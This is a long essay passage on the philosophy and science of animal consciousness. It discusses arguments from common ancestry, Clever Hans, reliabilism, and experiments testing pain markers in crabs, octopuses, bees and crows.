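Sober proposes that we can carry a sign of feeling from people to an animal when something connects the two. He thinks sample size is beside the point, unlike the critics of Mill who complained that one's own mind is too small a sample. If the contents of two urns of coloured balls are independent, you could draw a thousand balls from one and learn nothing about the other, but if they are related, you may learn something from a single ball. With people and animals, the connection may be descent from a common ancestor.

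Suppose people and dogs both yelp and pull away when injured. In people, pain causes this behaviour, but some unfelt mechanism could cause it too. Suppose also that a distant common ancestor did not behave this way and had neither pain nor the unfelt mechanism. If pain causes the behaviour in both species, it could have evolved just once, before their lineages separated. If pain causes it in people and the unfelt mechanism causes it in dogs, both had to evolve separately. Biologists who reconstruct family trees generally prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes.

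Sober justifies this preference by probability. He assumes that ancestors with a trait make it more likely that their descendants have it, that no evolutionary change is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they separate. It follows that:

probability that people feel pain, given that dogs do > probability that people feel pain, given that dogs have the unfelt mechanism

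What we know about ourselves is therefore evidence that dogs feel pain. The argument doesn't establish how strong that evidence is, but the evidence is usually weaker for more distantly related species. In Sober's model, the correlation between two species is the product of the numbers assigned to each stretch of the evolutionary tree between them. With invented numbers, two stretches of 0.9 between people and dogs give a correlation of 0.81, while stretches of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.36 between people and bees give about 0.13.

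The argument gives no support if the two species evolved the behaviour separately. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, but this "slave-making" has no common origin with the human kind, so it doesn't suggest that the ants have a slave-owner's motives. If people and crabs guard injuries, and many of the animals between them on the family tree do not, then guarding probably evolved twice, and supposing that it has two different causes makes the explanation no more complicated. The argument also fails if the two species are known to use relevantly different nervous machinery. Nor does it give support for creatures that share no ancestor with us, such as extraterrestrials and, Sober suggests, computers. Crabs might still feel pain in these cases, but the human case wouldn't help to establish that they do.

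A footnote in Sober's paper matters for pain. If the common ancestor of humans and dogs already had a mechanism that produced the behaviour without feeling, then supposing that dogs kept it requires no more evolutionary changes than supposing that they feel pain. Simple withdrawal reflexes are probably very old, so the parsimony argument for animal pain is weakest for the simplest behaviour.

Most dog owners know nothing about evolutionary trees. Sober says that my own mental state can indicate someone else's whether or not I know that it does, but he leaves open whether I am justified in relying on it if I don't know. Goldman would say that a dog owner is justified, provided that her way of judging what her dog feels is reliable.

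### Birch and his inner critic

In a 2024 dialogue with an imaginary critic, the philosopher Jonathan Birch infers, as Pargetter does, that other people are conscious because that best explains what they do and say. If they were zombies, there would be a "weird gulf" between him and them, for which he has no evidence. He makes the same inference about babies, who cannot talk. He then asks why a dog should be any different, since a feeling of excitement explains very well how it behaves when it chases a ball.

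The critic accepts this as everyday reasoning but not as science. Someone who sees odd footprints in the snow may infer a walker with odd shoes, but a physicist may not invent a particle to explain one odd track. The critic cites the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who wanted scientists to explain things only by causes they had independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing the effect. The critic argues that conscious states fail this test because some philosophers deny that they exist and others think they have no effect on behaviour. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, T. H. Huxley (1874) compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it.

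Birch answers that he went back to a museum because he had enjoyed his last visit, and he finds it incredible that the enjoyment itself played no part. The critic replies that psychology made progress by banning evidence from personal experience. Birch objects to a total ban because, if many animals are conscious, scientists who insist on it will keep missing an important truth. He and the critic leave the disagreement unresolved.

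Huxley's whistle is a smaller problem for reliabilism than for Birch's explanation. The whistle does not drive the train, but if it sounds only when there is steam in the boiler, it reliably indicates steam. Similarly, if one brain process produces both the pain and the flinch, the flinch can indicate pain even if the pain does nothing. Neither Armstrong nor Dretske required a fact to cause its sign. The critic is still right that someone has to establish the connection, and people can observe both the feeling and the behaviour only in their own case.

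Birch's argument about the weird gulf is also stronger for dogs than for bees. Positing a gulf between people and dogs is arbitrary because their brains are so much alike. But there are large differences between people and bees, as Morgan said, so a sceptic who suspects that one of them matters is not being arbitrary.

### Huxley's frog

Huxley describes a frog whose spinal cord has been cut in the middle of the back, so that it can't move its hind legs voluntarily. If an experimenter dabs acid on its side, below the cut, the nearest hind leg rubs the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg still, the frog eventually reaches across with the other one. We would take this for a sign of pain in an uninjured frog.

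When a frog rubs acid off its skin, its spinal cord may be producing the movement on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that the frog does this 95 per cent of the time whether or not it feels pain. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the rubbing is no evidence either way. Allen-Hermanson reports similar behaviour in mammals. A dog with a severed cord scratches the exact spot where its skin is irritated, and a rat's paw can even learn to distinguish harmful stimuli from others after the cord is cut.

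Huxley also discusses frogs that have lost the front part of the brain. Such a frog sits still and would starve if left to feed itself. But if you put it on your palm and slowly turn your hand over, it climbs carefully round the edge and settles on the back of your hand. If you prod it, it jumps and steers round a book that stands between it and the light.

Huxley argued from human cases that the frog with the cut cord feels nothing. A man with a broken back says that he feels nothing in his feet, yet his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. Huxley inferred that the frog's cord is no more conscious than the man's. He too was carrying a sign from people to animals, but he had a better basis than most, since people and frogs inherited their spinal cords from a common ancestor. He admitted that logic could not refute someone who claimed that the severed part of the cord has feelings of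 its own. The man could not report such feelings, because only the part of him above the injury controls his speech.

The experiment shows that rubbing off acid is no evidence either way about whether uninjured frogs feel anything. Huxley himself thought that animals were conscious, because they have a less developed form of the brain region on which human consciousness seems to depend, and because he doubted that anything as complex as consciousness had suddenly appeared in people.

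Sober's argument and Tye's rule both handle this case correctly. For Sober, the missing connection to the brain is a relevant difference in the nervous system, and for Tye it is a defeater. But biologists have to know about the difference to apply either one, and here it was obvious because someone had cut the spinal cord.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed that Hans could count, read and do arithmetic. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested this by asking the same kinds of question with and without the questioner knowing the answer. Hans read numbers from cards correctly in 98 per cent of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8 per cent when nobody present did. To test his arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst another. Hans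 gave the right sum in 3 of 31 trials when neither man knew the other's number, and in 29 of 31 when they did.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. The questioner bent forward very slightly after asking a question, which set Hans tapping, and jerked his head up slightly at the right number, which stopped him. Most questioners did not know they were doing this. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20 taps, Hans tapped 20.

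Hans's right answers did not show that he could add, because a horse that followed the questioner's movements would also have been right almost every time. More demonstrations of the usual kind would not have settled the question. The two explanations predict different results only when the questioner doesn't know the answer or the horse can't see him.

Before Pfungst's tests, Tye's rule favoured the view that the horse was doing arithmetic, since people get right answers by doing arithmetic. Morgan's canon would have favoured a lower faculty, but nobody knew of one that could produce the answers until Pfungst noticed the movements. Sober's argument does not support the arithmetic explanation, because horses and people did not inherit the habit of answering sums from a common ancestor.

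Hans's failure also differs from the frog's. Pfungst explained Hans's apparent arithmetic by another mental ability, the perception of movements that most human onlookers missed. Hans also fought against the reins when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst's result is evidence against Hans's ability to do arithmetic, but it is no evidence against his having experiences.

### Which process produced the belief?

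Both cases show that inferring a mind from behaviour works in some circumstances and not in others. This makes Goldman's process reliabilism hard to apply, because any belief results from many kinds of process at once. Armstrong faced the same generality problem in deciding how specific H could be, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against process reliabilism in 1998. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, vision, and visual experience of a maple tree in sunshine. Each kind of process may produce a different proportion of true beliefs, and it is not obvious which kind the theory should use.

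Suppose a biologist sees a crab guarding an injured claw and believes it is in pain. The table classifies this belief in four ways, using invented figures. Of 1,000 beliefs that some creature is in pain, 900 are about vertebrates, including people, and 810 of those are true. The other 100 are about invertebrates, including 40 about crabs. The last two columns show how many beliefs of each kind are true if crabs can feel pain and if they can't.

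| Process | Beliefs | True if crabs can feel pain | True if crabs feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading pain from behaviour | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 816 (82%) |
| Reading pain from behaviour in invertebrates | 100 | 30 (30%) | 6 (6%) |
| Reading pain from behaviour in crabs | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 |
| Reading pain from a crab's guarding an injured claw | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0 |

If justification requires a process to produce 75 per cent true beliefs, and crabs can feel pain, the biologist's belief is justified on the broadest description, unjustified on the next two and justified on the narrowest. If crabs feel nothing, her belief is still justified on the broadest description, because crabs are a small part of the total. If we narrowed the process until it covered only this belief, its share of true beliefs would be either 100 per cent or zero, so a lucky guess would count as justified, as it did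 when H was too specific.

Some reliabilists look to psychology for the right description of a belief-forming process. James Beebe starts with the procedure by which the believer processes information, then takes the broadest class of its uses that we cannot divide into groups with different success rates. If people read pain less accurately in crabs than in dogs, this method rightly separates the two. But we have to know the success rates before we can tell where to divide. Jeppe Dutant and Erik Olsson also object that Beebe's method either fails to pick out a single class or narrows it until a belief counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true. Jack Lyons uses the believer's procedure together with the psychological variables that affect it, such as lighting and attention. Whether crabs can feel pain is not one of these variables, so if the biologist processes a limping crab just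 as she processes a limping dog, Lyons's account seems to treat the two cases as the same process.

Others look to ordinary language. Olsson points out that people shown a labrador nearly always call it a dog, not an animal or a labrador, and suggests that they also choose a middle level of detail when they describe how someone came to believe something. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions. His subjects mostly chose the same verbs to describe how the characters did so, and they tended to call a belief justified when they thought the process reliable. People might well agree that the biologist "saw how it was behaving". But they would presumably judge the reliability of this process from experience with people and pets, so their agreement would not show that it is reliable with crabs.

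Jarrett Leplin counts a process as reliable if it would never produce false beliefs in normal conditions. Defenders of this kind of view can say that a demon's victims have justified beliefs, because normal conditions include no demon. But if the normal conditions for reading signs of pain are those in which people read them in one another, the belief that a crab is in pain could be justified in the same way even if no crab has ever felt anything.

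Juan Comesaña replies that the problem also arises for anyone who thinks a justified belief must be based on good evidence, because explaining what it is for a belief to be based on something raises the same difficulty. If reliabilists may use this notion too, the biologist's process is presumably believing that a crab is in pain on the basis of its guarding a claw. This seems the best description of what she did. According to the table, though, this process is right either 90 per cent of the time or never, depending on whether crabs can feel pain, which is what she wanted to know.

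Goldman doubts that we need to specify the process exactly. He describes Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable technique without being able to say what it is. Henry can do this because he sees which shots go in, just as Pfungst could count Hans's mistakes because he could find out the right answers. The biologist can't count how many of her beliefs about crabs are true unless she has some other way of telling when a crab is in pain.

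## Behavioural and neural markers of animal consciousness

Even if the biologist can't count her mistakes about crabs, she can ask whether a crab that guards its claw is more likely to be in pain. Researchers use the term "marker" for an observable feature that makes consciousness more probable but doesn't guarantee it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the search for markers of consciousness with the early study of gold. Long before anyone knew about atoms, people identified gold by its shine and how easily they could hammer it. Some of what they collected wasn't gold, and only the study of many samples revealed what the real ones had in common. Iron pyrites also shines, but a shiny lump was still more likely to be gold than a dull one.

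A marker is much weaker than an indicator in Dretske's strict sense, which must give what it indicates a probability of 1. A marker needs only a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that the feature is more common in conscious animals than in animals that feel nothing. It can also bear on whether bees feel anything at all, because a biologist who uses it leaves that question open instead of assuming the answer as background.

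People who disagreed about whether a lump was gold mostly agreed that shine was a good place to start, but once speech is set aside, researchers disagree even about which markers of consciousness to start with. Supporters of global workspace theory hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech, so they look for signs of working memory and attention. Supporters of integrated information theory think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and doubt that any ability is a good marker.

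### Choosing markers without a finished theory

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that starting with a theory of human consciousness and applying it to animals leads to a dilemma. The evidence for global workspace theory comes mostly from adults who can say what they experienced. This evidence suggests that a complete human workspace is enough for consciousness, but no other animal has one, and the evidence doesn't show which parts an animal could do without. A theory that requires only a midbrain would cover many more animals, but its evidence comes from people who can't report their experiences, such as children born with almost no cortex.

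Collecting similarities between animals and people without any theory doesn't work either. Nematode worms with 302 nerve cells can learn to avoid harmful things, and so can a rat's severed spinal cord. Anyone reluctant to credit them with feelings on this basis needs a reason to discount the similarity, and that reason will be theoretical.

Birch therefore proposes a minimal theory, the facilitation hypothesis, according to which perceiving something consciously makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use on that thing than perceiving it unconsciously does. Most theories of consciousness are compatible with this, though it rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to thought. Researchers would identify the abilities in the cluster through experiments on people, then look for them in animals. Birch suggests three candidate abilities.

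- **Trace conditioning** is learning to connect two events separated by a gap. In experiments by Clark and Squire in the late 1990s, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air on the eye a second later. Only those who were aware of how the two were related learned to blink at the tone. People distracted by another task could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped. Other laboratories have confirmed that learning across the gap requires awareness, but they disagree about whether learning with an overlap does too.
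- **Rapid reversal learning** is adjusting quickly when a signal changes its meaning. Travers, Frith and Shea (2018) showed people arrowheads before a target appeared on one side of a screen. In some trials they hid the arrowheads from awareness by masking them, which means showing another image straight afterwards. When the arrowheads began to point away from the target instead of towards it, people who had consciously seen them adapted within 100 trials, and people who hadn't did not.
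- **Cross-modal learning** connects information from different senses. Watching a speaker's lips can change the syllable we hear, but Palmer and Ramsey found that this effect disappeared when people did not consciously see the lips. In 2018 another group reported that people could connect sights and sounds they perceived unconsciously. Birch suspects that some of those people consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a word.

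If researchers found one of these abilities in a bee, a critic could reply that the bee might manage it unconsciously. Birch therefore proposes testing the whole cluster under masking. Suppose that bees have all three abilities, and that masking the signals removes all three but leaves simpler learning intact, as it seems to in people. This would suggest both that masking had made the bees' perception unconscious and that the abilities depend on conscious perception. Birch thinks this pattern would be much better evidence of consciousness than a list of abilities tested one at a time.

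According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a more specific marker called unlimited associative learning, which consists of four abilities. The animal can learn about new combinations, such as a certain smell together with a certain sound, and build long chains of associations. It can also learn across a gap in time and revalue things, for instance by coming to avoid what it used to seek. They consider finding all four abilities in an animal with a nervous system a compelling sign of consciousness, though they don't claim that the combination would be impossible without it. They think that vertebrates have it, and probably also arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Because the list is fixed, their proposal is easier to test and to refute than Birch's.

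### Consciousness or a strong signal?

Both proposals depend on experiments in which people learn something from stimuli they perceive consciously but not from stimuli they don't. In "Consciousness Doesn't Do That", the philosopher Matthias Michel objects that many of these experiments confuse consciousness with signal strength, by which he means how easily a person can detect a stimulus or tell it apart from others. A sudden loud noise has a stronger signal than a faint pattern that appears for a tenth of a second. People are more likely to be conscious of strong signals, and they may also learn more from them for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

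Differences in signal strength can make consciousness appear to improve learning when it has no effect. Suppose that people receive 100 strong signals and 100 weak ones, and are conscious of 90 of the strong signals and 10 of the weak ones. They learn from 80 per cent of the strong signals and 20 per cent of the weak ones, whether or not they are conscious of them. They therefore learn from 74 of the 100 signals they perceive consciously (72 strong and 2 weak) and 26 of the 100 they perceive unconsciously (8 strong and 18 weak). An experimenter who ignored signal strength would conclude that consciousness nearly triples learning.

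To separate consciousness from the ability to tell signals apart, experimenters can compare signals that are equally easy to tell apart but differ in whether people are conscious of them. Blindsight suggests that such pairs exist. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet in some tasks, such as guessing whether an X or an O has appeared there, they are right up to 90 per cent of the time. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has called for comparisons of this kind, but experimenters have rarely made them.

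In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel replies that controlling for signal strength could remove part of what the experimenter wants to measure. Someone studying whether height helps in basketball would not compare only players with equally long bones. Michel and Lau agree, but they say that signal strength differs from bone length because it can vary separately from consciousness, as it does in blindsight. Schwitzgebel points out that height can also vary separately from bone length. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. Comparing the same players in the morning and at night would still be an absurd way to study the effects of height.

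Signal strength might be a part of consciousness, as bone length is a part of height. According to global workspace theory, a conscious perception is one that is available for many uses, presumably including telling things apart. If so, an experimenter who holds signal strength fixed also partly holds consciousness fixed. Schwitzgebel concludes that the recommended controls, which hold signal strength fixed, are safe only if global workspace theory is false, so using them to refute the theory would be circular.

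His reply doesn't rescue the markers, however, and he doesn't claim that it does. He recommends Michel's paper to anyone tempted to infer that animals are conscious because they are capable of trace conditioning. If signal strength is separate from consciousness, any animal with sharp enough senses might learn across a gap whether or not it felt anything, and trace conditioning would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If signal strength is part of consciousness, the human experiments are stronger evidence, but a researcher would need something like global workspace theory to claim that it is, and the facilitation hypothesis was supposed to let her avoid choosing a theory.

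### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

The British government commissioned the *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* by Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) while considering whether its animal welfare laws should cover crabs, octopuses and their relatives. They searched over 300 scientific studies for evidence of sentience, mainly of pain. They distinguished pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which need not involve any feeling. For example, when you touch a hot stove, your hand begins to withdraw before it hurts.

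Of their eight criteria, four are about the nervous system and four about behaviour. The table gives their confidence that each of three groups of animals meets each criterion. Low confidence means the evidence was thin, not that the animals probably fail the criterion.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and their relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
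| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from those receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Responses to harm that painkillers, similar drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals can alter | High | Very high | Low |
| 5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured part, such as guarding or rubbing | Very high | Very high | High |
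| 7. Learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

Birch and colleagues counted the criteria that an animal met with high or very high confidence. Meeting three counted as "substantial" evidence of sentience, five as "strong" evidence and seven as "very strong" evidence. Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their relatives three. Schnell et al. have since updated the review for cephalopods and again found that octopuses meet seven, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. The counts partly reflect which animals scientists have studied, and very few have studied nautiluses.

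Counting criteria also gives some findings too much weight. An animal that meets the third criterion must also meet the first two, because a pathway can't connect receptors and brain regions that don't exist. Tracing this one pathway would therefore provide "substantial" evidence of sentience, although Birch and colleagues say that an animal without feelings could easily have the receptors. Squid and cuttlefish meet four criteria, including these three. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the review's foreword, raised a similar question about the fourth and eighth criteria, which both concern painkillers.

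### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one unless they have another to move into. They prefer some kinds of shell to others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel used this preference to test whether a crab's response to an electric shock is a reflex. If it is, a crab should leave its shell at the same voltage however good the shell is.

*Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. In one, the crabs received shocks of increasing voltage every two seconds until most of them came out. Crabs in flat periwinkle shells, which they prefer, left at an average of 17.7 volts, while those in the less popular top shells left at 14.99 volts. In another, crabs received ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Few left, but more left top shells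 than periwinkle shells. According to Elwood and Appel, some of those that came out then attacked the shell as if they were fighting another crab for it.

Most crabs stayed in their shells, and the experimenters offered them a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock. The shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Crabs behaved similarly even when the experimenters waited a day before offering the new shell. In a further experiment, the smell of a predator in the water also made crabs less likely to leave their shells. When the water smelled of a predator, 41 per cent came out, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent when it had no added smell.

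These are good reasons to think that leaving the shell isn't a reflex, but they don't show that the crab feels pain. Its nervous system might assign one value to the shock and another to the shell, compare them, and remember the result without the crab feeling anything. If such comparisons don't require feeling, we would expect to find them in very simple animals, and the nematode worm, with its 302 nerve cells, does choose between conflicting demands. Elwood himself says that trade-offs are consistent with pain but don't prove it.

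### Octopuses and the place where they were hurt

Robyn Crook's octopus experiment, published in 2021, used a method developed to study lasting pain in rodents. She injected acetic acid into one arm of each octopus and put the animal in one chamber of a tank. ScienceAlert's *Scientists identify the first strong evidence that octopuses likely feel pain* reports that the octopuses tended the injected spot for the whole 20-minute session, removing a small area of skin with their beaks. Afterwards they avoided the chamber. Crook then gave injected octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in another chamber, and they came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid did not.

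Only the injured octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received lidocaine. If lidocaine were pleasant in itself, the octopuses given salt water should have preferred that chamber too. The difference is what we would expect if the injured animals liked the chamber because their pain stopped there. D'Angelo (2021), in *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience*, suggested that the research might have settled whether invertebrates feel pain as something unpleasant.

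*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) cites an objection by Schnell and her co-authors that the lidocaine experiment lacked a control group of octopuses given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that group, it is hard to know how much the lidocaine contributed. The octopuses might have come to prefer the second chamber because the effects of the acid were wearing off by then, or because it wasn't the first one. This weakens the case that octopuses meet the eighth criterion, which Clayton considered convincing in its own right.

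Even if the experiment included the missing group, an unconscious explanation would still be possible. Lidocaine stops nerves from sending signals, and a learning system could treat the end of those signals as a reward and steer the octopus towards the place where it happened, without the animal feeling pain or relief. But the experiment would then exclude more alternatives than the crab experiments did, because the octopus would have to remember a place and value the end of an injury's effects, not only respond to the injury.

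### Bumblebees and hot sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, asked whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They tested 41 bees from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders, marked with one colour, always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two, marked with another, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Each bee visited the feeders first at room temperature and then again after the experimenters heated the two feeders that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

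When all four feeders contained the same solution, the bees avoided the hot ones, whose share of the feeding fell from 0.5 to 0.3. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. They also seemed to decide from memory. They landed on a feeder without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, which suggests that they had learned what each colour meant and no longer had to check. The decision must therefore have involved the brain and not only the nerves in the feet or mouthparts.

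A simple unconscious process could explain this result. A bee could learn a single value for each colour, raised by sugar and lowered by heat, and fly to the colour with the highest value. The experiment does not show whether the bee felt pain when heat lowered a colour's value. Gibbons and colleagues call their result consistent with a capacity for pain but not a formal proof of it. Two years later, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) reported a further marker, which corresponds to the sixth criterion in the table.

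### Brain activity in crows

Every behaviour seems to have a possible unconscious explanation, so looking inside the brain may seem more promising. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) took this approach with two carrion crows. A grey square flashed on a screen in half the trials, and the screen stayed blank in the rest. After 2.5 seconds a coloured cue appeared. When the cue was red, the crow earned a reward for moving if the square had appeared and for keeping still if it hadn't. A blue cue reversed the rule. The crows learned to do this almost perfectly when the square was easy to see.

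The researchers then made the square so faint that the crows responded as if they had seen it only about half the time. During these trials, they recorded the activity of 480 nerve cells in a brain region that functions similarly to the human prefrontal cortex. Some cells responded to how bright the square was. Others fired differently for equally bright squares, depending on whether the crow was about to respond as if it had seen one. This difference can't simply have reflected preparation for a movement, because the crow didn't yet know whether the cue would be red or blue. Nieder's group concluded that they had found a marker of consciousness in birds.

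Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, explain why a critic could disagree. The cells are a marker of consciousness only if the crow's movement reports what it consciously saw, and people can respond to things they don't consciously see. For example, a masked stop signal can make someone hold back a movement. In people, masked signals seem to influence only a limited range of prepared responses, which might suggest that the crows' more complicated rule requires consciousness. But the crows had practised the rule until they rarely made mistakes, so their responses may have been prepared too.

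Neural evidence doesn't avoid the problem with behavioural evidence, because we need some behaviour to identify which brain activity goes with experience. Interpreting behaviour can also depend on assumptions about the brain. Crump and Birch discuss a study in which macaques behaved strikingly like people who were seeing things consciously in some trials and unconsciously in others. The researchers had excluded other explanations only for the people, so applying the result to macaques assumes that their brains work in much the same way as human brains.

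### Adding markers together

A biologist who finds several markers in the same animal would like to know how much more they tell her than one does. Suppose that she starts with a credence of 0.10 that hermit crabs feel pain. She gives 0.60 to the possibility that they have only reflexes and 0.30 to the possibility that their brains weigh harm against other things without any feeling. She then learns that they trade shocks against shell quality. Let the probability of this be 0.9 if they feel pain, 0.9 if they weigh things up without feeling, and 0 if they have only reflexes. If they don't feel pain, the probability of the trade-off is:

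(0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.9) / 0.90 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Her prior odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a credence of 0.25.

Now suppose that she finds two more markers, such as guarding an injury and learning to avoid a place, and that each would also have a likelihood ratio of 3 if she had found it alone. If the three are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

odds of pain = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

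Her credence rises to 0.75. Independence here means that, once we know whether the animal feels pain, finding one marker doesn't change the probability of the others.

But all three might reflect one capacity, the ability to process harm in the brain instead of by reflex. The trade-off has already ruled out the possibility that crabs have only reflexes. The other markers are just as likely if the crabs weigh things up without feeling as if they feel pain, so their ratio is now 1:

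odds of pain = 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3

Her credence stays at 0.25, and twenty more markers of this kind would not change it. If two of the markers reflect the same capacity and the third is independent, the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, and her credence is 0.50. To do better, she needs a marker that distinguishes pain from unfelt weighing rather than from reflexes.

Birch wants the abilities in his cluster to come and go together. If they do, they probably have a common cause, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. His masking test is meant to show that the common cause is conscious perception. A critic who agrees with Michel will say that masking also weakens the signal, which could disrupt all the abilities at once.

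The ratios in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Experiments on people can show how often they learn across a gap when they are conscious of the signals and when they aren't, but those figures compare two states of a creature we already know to be conscious. The biologist needs to know how common the ability is among conscious species and among species that feel nothing, and she has no agreed list of either.

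Without such a list, researchers have to rely on judgment. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, proposes that supporters of a theory derive several markers from it and give each a weight. A supporter of global workspace theory might give a probability of 0.9 that a creature with a complete human-like workspace is conscious, and 0.2 for one whose brain merely shares information widely. De Weerd would leave the weights to experts and adjust them as evidence comes in, for instance if someone could still describe their experiences normally after a brain injury had destroyed part of the workspace. These weights are probabilities of consciousness given the marker, not likelihood ratios. As with the cat's face, they depend on how probable consciousness was beforehand, so a weight that suits apes may be far too high for snails.

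Experts also disagree about the ratios themselves. Integrated information theorists who doubt that abilities are relevant would put the ratio close to 1 for every marker in this section, except perhaps the neural ones. Michel's objection would lower the ratios for trace conditioning and similar kinds of learning. De Weerd acknowledges that we should perhaps have very low confidence in every current theory, in which case it is too early to derive weights from any of them.

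If a marker is more common in conscious animals than in others, its absence is more common in the others. So finding the marker should raise our credence that an animal is conscious, and looking for it without finding it should lower that credence. Many researchers accept the first claim but reject the second, a view De Weerd calls the asymmetry thesis. The effect of a marker's absence can be tiny, though. A marker found in 90% of conscious animals and 30% of others has a likelihood ratio of 3, and its absence would lower a credence of 0.10 to about 0.016. A marker found in 3% of conscious animals and 1% of others has the same ratio, but its absence would lower the credence only to 0.098. If no one has looked for the marker, the credence should not change.

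In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Giving them morphine first did not reduce these responses. Many researchers would have counted a reduction as evidence of pain, so the lack of one must count against pain, though only a little, because crabs might feel pain that morphine doesn't relieve. Birch and colleagues allowed for this by accepting other drugs under their fourth criterion. However, the more drugs researchers try, the more likely it is that one will alter the crabs' behaviour for some reason unrelated to pain, so they need to report the failures along with the successes.

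A likelihood ratio estimated for animals may also be wrong for other things. Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews make this point about language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of descriptions of what people say and do when they are in pain, afraid or pleased, and they can learn to reproduce these patterns whether or not they feel anything. Birch and Andrews call this the gaming problem. Imitation can't explain why a crab guards its injured claw, because crabs don't learn from human writing. But it is always a possible explanation of a language model's behaviour, and it becomes a better one the more closely that behaviour matches ours. In language models, the false-alarm rate of a behavioural marker could therefore be almost as high as its hit rate, even if the same marker is good evidence in crabs.

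## Testing a sign when the feeling cannot be observed

To measure a sign's hit rate, we have to know in which cases the condition is present. A laboratory can test a pregnancy kit by waiting to see who gives birth, but waiting won't show whether a crab was in pain. The developers of the Feline Grimace Scale checked it against another scale of cat behaviour, but a sceptic can ask how anyone checked that scale. Each of us can directly compare outward signs only with our own feelings.

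Calibration means finding out how accurate a detection method is and correcting it. If nobody can calibrate signs of feeling, the likelihood ratios in the previous section are guesses.

### Sceptics who do not demand certainty

Some scientists doubt the evidence for animal consciousness even though they would accept much less than certainty. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, calls verbal report the best measure of consciousness, though an imperfect one. People can respond to what they are conscious of by talking about it or by non-verbal means, such as reaching for it, but they can respond to what they are not conscious of only non-verbally. An animal's responses are all non-verbal, so we can't tell from them which ones go with experience. LeDoux thinks consciousness is hard to verify without language, but not that a creature needs language to be conscious.

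LeDoux's main evidence is that the bodily signs of fear can occur in people who report no fear. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux 2022) describes experiments in which people saw threatening images too briefly to be aware of them. Their bodies reacted, and so did the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps control defensive behaviour, but they did not report feeling afraid, even when pressed. So these reactions can occur without fear. The experiments don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, where threats usually last long enough to notice.

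LeDoux is more confident about other people because human brains all have the same basic parts. He suggests that if research shows that certain areas in the middle of the frontal cortex support a basic, wordless kind of experience in people, other mammals might have it too, because they share those areas. This resembles Sober's argument from common ancestry. LeDoux calls his version speculation and does not extend it beyond mammals.

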